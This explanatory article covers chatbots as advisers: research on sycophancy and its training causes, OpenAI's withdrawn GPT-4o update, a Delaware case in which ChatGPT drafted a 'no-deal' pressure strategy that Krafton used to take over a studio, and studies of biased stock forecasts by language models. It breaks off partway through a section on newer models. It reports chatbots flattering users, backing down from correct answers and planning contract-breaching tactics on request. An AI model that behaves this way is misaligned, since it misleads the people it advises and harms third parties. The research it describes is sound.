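# Using a chatbot as a thought partner in high-stakes decisions: money, business strategy, negotiation and mental health

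## What a chatbot does when asked for advice, and why it tends to agree

A chatbot, or assistant, is a product that lets people converse with a large language model. The model is a program that a company first trains on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation, and then trains further to answer requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the largest audience, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use chatbots to draft letters and look things up, and many also talk through decisions with them, such as whether to take a job, sell shares or confront a partner.

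A chatbot is a thought partner when a person uses it to reason about a decision that they still make themselves. A person delegates a decision when they let the chatbot's reasoning replace their own, even if they formally make it. For example, a manager who signs a contract because a chatbot approved of it, and who could not explain what is good about the contract, has delegated the decision. Delegation can be hard to notice in oneself, because a fluent explanation one has just read can feel a lot like one's own thinking.

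### Who asks, and about what

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By December 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion. The actual number of people is probably lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, according to Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

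The share of chatbot use that is advice depends on how advice is defined. According to a United Nations University summary of usage data, about 29% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 sought "practical guidance", and over 70% of all messages were unrelated to work. But practical guidance includes workout plans and homework help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% of a million Claude conversations sampled from March and April 2026 qualified. Of the conversations that qualified, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some users said they asked Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

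*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) describes a spring 2026 Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. The share was about a quarter among younger adults and 7% among baby boomers. Only 3% of all adults trusted AI "a great deal" with money, so many people seem to consult it without much faith in it. By contrast, nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). People can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong, which matters a good deal for how companies train these systems.

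### How companies train an assistant

A company first trains the program on a vast quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it can predict fairly well how a passage continues. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps of training. The company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When scoring, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

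The scores used in training often come from human comparisons. Paid raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so the company trains a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answer a rater would pick, and uses those predictions to score the answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

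Someone can check a chatbot's answer to a sum or a piece of code, but advice is harder to check. A rater who reads a reply to a person thinking of leaving a job can judge whether the reply is clear, kind and plausible. The rater can't see whether leaving was wise, because that becomes clear a year later, when no rater is there to record it. If raters even slightly prefer replies that side with the user, training can teach the chatbot to side with users too. The result is sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want to hear instead of to the evidence.

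Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, all since replaced: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers asked them to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user liked it and more negative when the user disliked it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

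The same researchers then looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was limited, though, since any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

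The preference model used to train Claude 2 did worse. It scored a reply that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the endorsements were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning started, so reinforcement learning cannot be the whole cause.

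### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT started uncritically praising virtually any idea, and users complained that it was supporting delusions. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

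OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and it does not establish how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI's first note on the withdrawal had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

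Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour plainly contradicted the Model Spec, which has a whole section against sycophancy. That written rule did not prevent the release, because the user approval that had helped to cause the sycophancy also helped the update pass review.

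OpenAI also learned that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

### How much the ratings explain

The explanation that chatbots tend to agree because of human ratings now looks incomplete. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence for it as mostly observational. According to the paper, sycophancy can grow during training on human feedback, but earlier work does not cleanly separate the effect of the scores from that of the training method.

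*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three collections of human comparisons, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. In a collection with raters from five countries, the two figures were nearly equal. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user had the facts right. But when a user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the sort of thing people ask a chatbot about after a quarrel, voters on the public rating site Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. The five-country raters slightly disfavoured it.

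So raters do not simply prefer flattery. Training might still strengthen a weak preference for it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons to test this.

They did find another possible reason chatbots tend to agree. Companies also use language models as raters, and these need marking guides. The researchers had a model write guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them, although the instructions had not mentioned agreement. A small model trained on such guides agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on guides for the opposite qualities. The team had deliberately picked qualities likely to show the effect, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

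Information about the user can also make an assistant more likely to agree. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models' rates ranged from under 1% to almost 48%. These figures come from invented users and questions designed to draw out agreement, so they are not rates for everyday use, and newer versions have already replaced some of the models. Still, the models differ so much that any general statement about how often chatbots agree with people is doubtful. The user's manner also made a difference, with an average rate of 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

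Companies can also train chatbots to be less sycophantic. Anthropic trained Claude on practice conversations based on the ways people push back on it, and the next version was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions. Other changes to the model may account for part of the drop.

Most sycophancy is less obvious than in the GPT-4o episode. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants stated which option they favoured before consulting a chatbot. The chatbot gave roughly five arguments for that option for every three against it. Because such a reply includes both sides, a reader could easily mistake it for a balanced one. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found about the same average level of sycophancy, with no upward trend over time. These figures don't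 show whether a slant of this size leads people to make worse decisions.

### Four faults in advice

People also blame sycophancy for failures that have other causes. Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot whether to open a second café.

A chatbot may just agree with the user. For example, it may give a business owner reasons to expand because the owner sounds keen, when it would have given reasons to wait if the owner had sounded tired of the business.

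The chatbot may instead give a café owner stock advice, such as to try a market stall first, watch the cash flow and hire a good manager. This doesn't flatter the owner and may be decent advice, but every café owner gets it, so it would be a mistake to take it for an analysis of this particular café. People can easily confuse stock answers with independent judgement because they sometimes go against what the user hoped to hear.

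The chatbot may also be working from an incomplete account. The owner did not think to mention that the lease on the first café runs out in spring, which an accountant who knew the business might have asked about. Anthropic saw a similar problem in conversations about relationships, where Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Even an assistant that wasn't sycophantic could reach the same bad conclusion from the same incomplete facts.

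Chatbots can also give overconfident advice, stated with more certainty than its accuracy justifies. The chatbot tells the café owner, without evidence, that the new shop will pay for itself in eighteen months. Anthropic's examples include telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Even when overconfident advice is broadly right, a person who would have kept some money in reserve may decide not to because the advice sounded certain.

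These faults often occur together, because a chatbot is more likely to agree with a one-sided story and a confident tone hides what the story leaves out. But they need different remedies. Telling the chatbot to be more critical may make it agree less, but it still won't know about facts the user left out, such as the lease.

### When agreement is informative

The café owner learns something from a chatbot's approval of the plan only if the chatbot would have objected to a bad one. Similarly, if a former employer writes a glowing reference for everyone who worked there, a new employer can't use the references to tell the excellent workers from the poor ones, even though some of the praise is true.

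An assistant's agreement is warranted if it would not have agreed had the plan or belief been bad. Being correct is not enough, because an assistant that always agrees will sometimes be correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could judge whether a user's claim deserved agreement because they had labelled the claims beforehand. Someone making a real decision has no such labels, so they can't tell whether their plan is good from the agreement of an assistant that always agrees.

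A chatbot that finds fault with everything, perhaps because the user told it to be harsh, is no better a guide than one that approves of everything. Its answer helps the user judge a plan only if the answer changes with the plan's quality. A stock answer does not change, and neither does an answer to a description that leaves out the plan's main flaw.

One conversation about one plan rarely shows whether the chatbot is simply agreeing. The café owner sees how it responds to the plan as described, but would have to ask again to find out how it would respond to a worse one.

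## Krafton's chief executive and the $250 million earnout

Changhan Kim is the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher. In June 2025 he consulted ChatGPT about a payment of up to $250 million that Krafton expected to owe and he hoped to avoid. ChatGPT gave the sound but unwelcome answer that the payment would be difficult to cancel. Kim then asked for a strategy, and Krafton carried out most of what ChatGPT wrote. A court later found that Krafton had broken its contract.

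The most detailed account is the judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026). Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the people who had sold Krafton a studio called Unknown Worlds. Vice Chancellor Will decided the case on 16 March 2026 after a three-day trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury.

### What Krafton had agreed to pay

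Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the maker of the video game Subnautica, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and agreed to pay up to $250 million more as an earnout, a part of the price that it would owe only if the business met a revenue target after the sale.

Krafton would owe nothing on the studio's first $69.8 million of revenue, and $3.12 for every dollar above that, up to a cap of $250 million. The earnout would be about $94 million if revenue came to $100 million, and would reach the cap at about $150 million. Only the best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025 counted, though the sellers could extend the period to the middle of 2026.

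Krafton would owe more than $3 for each dollar of revenue the studio earned between $69.8 million and $150 million. If a game came out so late that its sales fell outside the earnout period, Krafton would keep the revenue and owe nothing on it.

The sellers had negotiated protection against this. The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep operational control, including over when to release a game, as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty. It also promised not to take actions meant mainly to deprive the sellers of the earnout.

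The earnout did not require the three men to stay. If one of them resigned, the revenue counted toward it would fall by $1 million, lowering the earnout by about $3 million at most.

### From a warning to a takeover

The studio planned to release Subnautica 2 in early access in August 2025, selling the game before it was finished and improving it using players' feedback. In May, Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Under the earnout formula, the lower figure implies revenue of about $131 million. Krafton estimated that the studio was worth only about $93.5 million.

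Kim had led the purchase and thought Krafton had overpaid. He feared paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover", and he began to consider firing Cleveland, McGuire and Gill. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him in writing that if the studio met its sales target, Krafton would very probably owe the earnout "regardless of the dismissal with cause", and might also face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

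Kim asked ChatGPT and got much the same answer. "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out," he wrote to Park. He complained that Krafton could "only be dragged around" under such a contract. Moments later, Park sent him the clause that gave the three executives operational control.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim then set up a task force called Project X, which was to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT how to proceed if there was no deal. It wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim sent to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, and described three examples:

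| What ChatGPT recommended | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute early on as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites on 12 June, saying that it had asked the founders to lead the game again and, falsely, that they were considering it |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Took control of the game's publishing on Steam, the studio's largest PC store, so that the studio could not release it |
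| Prepare legal material, including memoranda on the contract and a log of all communications | Sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work |

ChatGPT's plan also included retention packages for key staff and a mix of pressure and incentives to get moderates at the studio to push for a compromise.

Krafton and the three executives negotiated for a while. When the talks stalled, Yoon told Kim on 27 June that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release Subnautica 2 prematurely. It also removed them from the studio's board, and the new board resolved that the game could not come out in early access without its approval.

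### The judgment and the settlement

By the November 2025 trial, Krafton had stopped relying on the claim that the game wasn't ready. It argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly semi-retired, and that all three executives had copied large amounts of company data.

Will rejected both arguments. The founders had stepped back from making games, but they had been open about it, and Krafton had known since 2024 and supported Cleveland's film work. Copying the data was wrong, but the executives had done it to protect the studio's work during Krafton's takeover, and they had kept the data confidential and returned it. Neither act was intentionally dishonest, so Krafton had no valid cause to dismiss them and no right to take control of the studio.

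The court put Gill back in charge, with authority over the release, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. It did not reinstate the founders, because under the contract one of the three was enough to keep operational control with the sellers' side. It extended the earnout period to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days of Gill's absence, and the sellers could add another six months. The court left damages for a second phase. Krafton said it respectfully disagreed with the ruling, according to Wccftech's *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO*.

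Subnautica 2 came out in early access on 14 May 2026 and sold more than five million copies in 22 days (Gamereactor, *Subnautica 2 tops 5 million sales with 91% Steam rating*, 2026). Krafton had forecast that an August 2025 release would sell about 1.67 million copies by the end of that year. The Express Tribune reported in late May that the game's sales had already triggered the earnout (*Subnautica 2 success triggers $250m earnout payment for Krafton amid legal dispute*, 2026).

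On 1 July 2026, a year to the day after the dismissals, Krafton disclosed that the two sides had settled and that the sellers' representative had withdrawn the suit, but it did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). According to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026), Gill told Bloomberg that everyone at the studio, including people who had joined after the sale, would receive a bonus in three annual instalments. He said the game's developers would get significantly more than under the original agreement. Kim kept his job, but Gill left again, as Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) also reports.

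Good sales in May 2026 do not show what state the game was in the previous August, because the studio had nine more months to work on it. The Next Web therefore goes too far in saying that the game's success effectively proved the executives right about Krafton's motives. The success does show that Krafton's attempt to avoid the earnout failed. Krafton made a net loss in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of an earnout payment, according to 문 (2026), in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*. The terms of the settlement are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Krafton paid more or less than the $191.8 million it originally forecast.

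### A request that takes the goal for granted

ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel was not what Kim wanted to hear, so sycophancy does not explain it, even though OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update only five weeks before his chats. The answer matched Park's warning and the contract, under which the earnout depended on the studio's revenue and not on who ran it. Kim had a sound answer from both ChatGPT and Park before Krafton did any of the things that led to the judgment against it.

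The failure came when Kim moved from asking whether Krafton could avoid the earnout to asking for a strategy in case the other side wouldn't agree. ChatGPT could have answered the question with a no, but the request took the goal for granted, so a reply without a strategy would have looked like a failure to do the task. The law firm Sidley writes in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that ChatGPT had called the earnout difficult to cancel but "nevertheless provided a strategy to do so as requested".

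Prioritising control over publishing made financial sense, because Krafton could then delay the game until its sales no longer counted towards the earnout. ChatGPT also recommended getting outside advice. But in the passages that Will quotes, it did not warn that locking the sellers out of Steam would break the contract, which gave them the right to decide when to launch the game. Park had sent Kim the relevant clause.

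The assistant would probably have written a strategy on request whether the goal was wise or foolish, so the strategy does not count as warranted agreement with the goal. But a document with a "pressure and leverage package" and an "implementation roadmap" can still feel like an endorsement from an adviser who believes the goal is achievable, and the reader may forget that the same adviser had doubts a few days earlier. Whether Kim took it that way is unknown.

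Most requests assume a goal, which is usually harmless. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter normally wants a letter and would be annoyed to get a lecture about the job market. But when the goal itself is doubtful, an assistant can do every task well and still help the user towards a bad result, because the user never asked it to examine the goal. Kim could have asked what the contract allowed Krafton to do if the talks failed, but this would have helped only if he had been willing to accept the answer.

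### Would Kim have done the same without a chatbot?

Kim may well have tried to avoid the earnout without the chatbot, because his motive predated these chats. On 20 May he had told Cleveland that paying the earnout could greatly reduce the studio's book value, and had asked whether there was any need to rush the release. A week later some Krafton executives said the game was not ready, and Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague that people seemed to be making up excuses not to pay. Kim was already thinking about dismissals when Park warned him about them.

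Kim also had plenty of human help. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT*, he said he had talked to Krafton's legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams, and had used ChatGPT to get faster answers, "just like Google search". On 4 June Yoon circulated a list of next steps and a draft announcement to fans, which suggested the game would be late and the founders had not been involved in it. He seems to have done this shortly before ChatGPT wrote the no-deal strategy. If so, ChatGPT's recommendation to win over the fans early added little to what Krafton was already preparing.

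On the other hand, Will found that ChatGPT had suggested Project X and that Krafton locked down Steam as ChatGPT had recommended. The close match between the plan and Krafton's later actions doesn't prove that the plan caused them. A determined buyer with a legal department might well have thought of locking down Steam without help. A human adviser might have refused to write such a plan, or insisted on reviewing the contract first. But Krafton's own lawyers wrote the letter to the founders, and Park's warning did not stop the takeover.

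Most plausibly, the goal was Kim's own and ChatGPT made it quicker and easier to pursue. Kim himself decided to fight the earnout, but he seems to have left much of the thinking about how to do it to ChatGPT. It is hard to tell from a single case how much difference this made, and the record has gaps. Kim deleted the chats about cancelling the earnout and about the no-deal scenario, although others from around the same time survive. His exact requests are therefore unknown. He may have described the contract badly, or ChatGPT may have given warnings that he did not pass on to Yoon. His remark that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult might mean that its earlier replies were more encouraging, though one phrase is weak evidence for that.

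The judgment also doesn't identify which OpenAI model Kim used. OpenAI has released several newer models since June 2025, and they might respond differently to the same requests.

### How the chats became evidence

Before an American trial, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, including emails and internal messages. This is called discovery. But confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer are privileged, which means the other side generally can't obtain them.

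Sidley explains that Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT were not privileged because he had not obtained the advice through a lawyer. A person can therefore get the same answer from a chatbot as from a lawyer, but without the same protection. This is the law firm's explanation, not a court ruling. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger point out in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the judgment sets no new legal standard for the use of AI. They say more cautiously that such communications "may not be privileged", and they describe the law in this area as developing rapidly.

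Kim deleted the chats, but some of their contents still reached the court. He had forwarded the no-deal strategy to Yoon and told Park what ChatGPT had said about the earnout, and those messages survived. He testified that he deleted the chats because they contained confidential company information, which he had learned OpenAI could use for training. Before his testimony became public, Krafton had denied that he asked ChatGPT for a way out of the payment. It called the claim a distraction and accused Cleveland of reminding the other two executives to delete anything "incriminating" from their own ChatGPT accounts, according to PC Gamer's *Krafton CEO allegedly asked ChatGPT to help him find a way out*. The judgment does not rest on that accusation.

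Will relied mainly on the wording of the contract and on what Krafton already knew about the founders' roles. Both would have been the same if Kim had never used ChatGPT, so the chats probably did not decide the case, although news coverage may suggest that they did. They mattered more as evidence of motive. For example, Krafton found out about the copied data only after the dismissals, so it had to prove that it would have dismissed the executives for that alone. The judge did not believe this and cited evidence that Krafton's real concern was the earnout, including Project X, the ChatGPT strategy and Kim's complaint about being dragged around.

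The chats could have done Krafton more damage in the second phase of the case, where one open question was whether Krafton had acted mainly to deprive the sellers of the earnout, which the contract forbade. People tend to tell a chatbot plainly what they are trying to achieve, because that gets them a useful reply, so their chats can become a record of their intentions. Dhanawade and colleagues expected that the deleted logs might also count against Krafton at that stage, but the case settled first. They advise companies to handle chats about a deal as carefully as any other unprivileged messages, and to have a policy on how long to keep them.

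## Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

We can't know what Krafton's chief executive would have done in June 2025 without ChatGPT. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who consults the chatbot and comparing the groups. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in Harvard Business Review in July 2025, describes such an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Participants who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to one another became more cautious and more accurate.

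### How the forecasts changed

Nvidia makes chips for AI, and its share price had risen steeply. In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), researchers showed each participant a chart of the recent price and asked for a private forecast of the price one month later. They then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

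The two groups made similar first forecasts. After consulting ChatGPT, participants raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while those who had talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved significantly more accurate.

The researchers used decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because someone who forecasts $142.60 seems surer than someone who forecasts $140. Participants gave decimals significantly more often after consulting ChatGPT, and less often after talking to peers. This is a rough measure, because chatbots often give exact figures, and a manager who copied one from ChatGPT would count as more confident without feeling any surer. Çelebi gives only the direction of the changes in accuracy and precision, so it is hard to tell how much these changes would have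 mattered to an investor.

### What one share over one month can show

The accuracy finding is the weakest part of the experiment. Raising the forecasts made them worse and lowering them made them better, so the price probably ended up below most of the first forecasts. If so, anything that made people more cautious would have helped that month. If Nvidia's price had jumped instead, the executives who used ChatGPT might have looked better informed than their colleagues. Having 300 participants doesn't solve this, because they all forecast the same share and the researchers could check them against very few outcomes, perhaps only one.

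The shift in the forecasts is better supported, since it does not depend on what the price did later. But it may be specific to rising shares, because the experiment used only one share, which had been rising. It therefore can't show whether the chatbot's answers extrapolate recent trends, which would lower forecasts for a falling share, or are optimistic whatever the trend, which would raise them.

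The experiment compared ChatGPT with peer discussion and had no group that went without advice. Part of the $7.31 difference comes from the discussions, which lowered forecasts. The $5.11 rise is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect, but people may revise a forecast just because someone asks for it again, and a group without advice would have shown by how much. The experiment therefore suggests that executives who consult ChatGPT instead of their colleagues will be more optimistic about a rising share, but it does not show that they would do worse than executives who consulted nobody. Managers can also do both, and the researchers recommend getting a first assessment from AI and then having a team debate it.

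The executives used a version of ChatGPT without current market data. An assistant that can look up the day's prices and news might give different advice, so newer products may not shift forecasts by the same amount.

### Why the forecasts might have risen

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Its detailed, confident answers may have led the executives to trust their own judgement less, or to feel that they now knew everything they needed to. ChatGPT also lacks the unease that a person may feel when looking at a very steep price chart. In the discussion groups, people heard other views and did not want to look naive, which may have moderated extreme forecasts. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiment had only two groups and could not separate them.

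Some separate evidence suggests that people follow a chatbot more readily than a person. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. However, these chatbots were promoting a particular fund, whereas ChatGPT presumably was not promoting Nvidia.

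To test whether ChatGPT extends trends, researchers can give a model past returns and ask for a forecast, with no executives involved. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) did this, mainly with GPT-4o. They used 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten shares by expected performance over the following week. They gave GPT-4o the shares' returns over the previous 12 weeks, without company names, and asked it to rank them too.

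Shares that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse in the following week, but both GPT-4o and the human contestants ranked them higher. In GPT-4o's rankings, the latest week had more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times in the humans' rankings. The shares that GPT-4o ranked higher tended, if anything, to do worse.

The pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow. GPT-4o also followed trends when it was given price charts, as the executives had been. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly in forecasts for the whole American stock market. GPT-4o mostly cited recent gains when asked to explain its market forecasts.

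A user can't easily remove this tendency by asking for a more careful forecast. A general instruction to avoid human biases made little difference. The most effective prompt explained that investors tend to expect recent trends to continue and that such expectations predict returns poorly. It reduced the weight the models put on the latest month by about a third. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, points out that the models show these biases despite already having knowledge of the research on them.

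Further training works better. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found the same bias in Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights. For each extra percentage point a share had gained in the latest month, the model forecast a return about 0.39 points higher for the next. After the researchers trained it on what actually happened to such shares, it forecast a return 0.12 points lower for each extra point. The training cost a few hundred dollars, but it is a job for a developer, not something a manager can do with a ChatGPT subscription.

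Some models extend trends more than others. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on artificial series of numbers in which the researchers knew how long a change tended to last. GPT-4o and two smaller models from other companies overestimated how long changes would last. Larger models from the same period, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were close to correct. Real share prices are harder to interpret than an artificial series, but the result suggests that other chatbots might have advised the executives differently.

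### Optimistic forecasts and narrow ranges

Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was too optimistic in general. They picked 500 random cases from 1926 to 2023, each covering one share in one month, and gave the model up to ten years of earlier monthly returns. Its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, compared with an average of 1.38% in the data it had received and an actual average return of 1.12%. The gap between the forecast and actual returns could be chance in a sample of this size, but it was highly statistically significant when the researchers ran 10,000 cases.

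This general optimism is probably too small to explain the Nvidia result. For a $150 share, forecasting a 2.0% rise instead of 1.12% adds about $1.30 to the predicted price, but the executives raised their forecasts by $5.11. If ChatGPT's advice caused the increase, the advice was probably more optimistic about Nvidia than about an average share, and the steep price chart is an obvious reason.

A forecast of a single price also doesn't show how far off it might be, so it is better to ask for a range. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of $90 to $110 for a share's price in a month, meaning an 80% chance that the price will fall in that range. One month can't show whether the forecaster was right to be that sure, because the price could be $115 even if the 80% was correct. Over a hundred such forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals should contain the actual price about 80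 times. If they contain it only 60 times, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident.

GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained the actual return 69% of the time. Cutting off the highest and lowest tenth of each share's past returns would have produced intervals that contained it 78% of the time. Returns were above GPT-4o's interval 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, when each figure should have been 10%. GPT-4o underestimated how often a share does extremely well, even though its average forecast was too high.

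The evidence that the intervals are too narrow is weaker than it looks. In the February 2025 version of the paper, which used 10,000 cases, the intervals contained 76.9% of the returns, only about two percentage points less than the simple rule. To save money, the later version used only 500 cases, made up of ten shares from each of 50 months. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so a few unusual months could have affected the result.

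Executives can be much worse at giving ranges that contain the outcome. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues cite, the 80% intervals that chief financial officers gave for the stock market contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The tasks differed, and GPT-4o had ten years of data, but its ranges might well have been better than those many executives would give unaided. The participants in the Nvidia experiment each gave a single price, so they had no use for such ranges.

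### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

A model can also be too optimistic because it lacks information. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked both models to forecast the share prices of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for the end of 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended.

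The OpenAI model's share price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average share price. Its errors were 12.3% larger for share prices and 68% larger for earnings per share. The two models did not differ significantly when forecasting American companies.

The OpenAI model was probably more optimistic because it had been trained on less news about the Chinese companies, especially bad news. It was most optimistic about companies whose negative coverage American media had missed the most, and more pessimistic than DeepSeek where they had missed good news. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. It was also absent for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a general bias toward Chinese companies does not explain it.

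Nvidia gets plenty of coverage in America, but the version of ChatGPT the executives used lacked recent market data. This could have made its advice too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what had happened since its training. A user who consults only one model cannot see such a gap in the answer. Pasting in recent news may fill it, but asking the model to be less optimistic would not.

### Tests of newer models

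Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Nvidia experiment with executives and a 2026 model. The closest study, *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested models on their own. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 had access to prices and news up to a given date and forecast the share prices of large American companies. The 396 tasks started between May 2025 and June 2026 and covered periods of one day to about six months.

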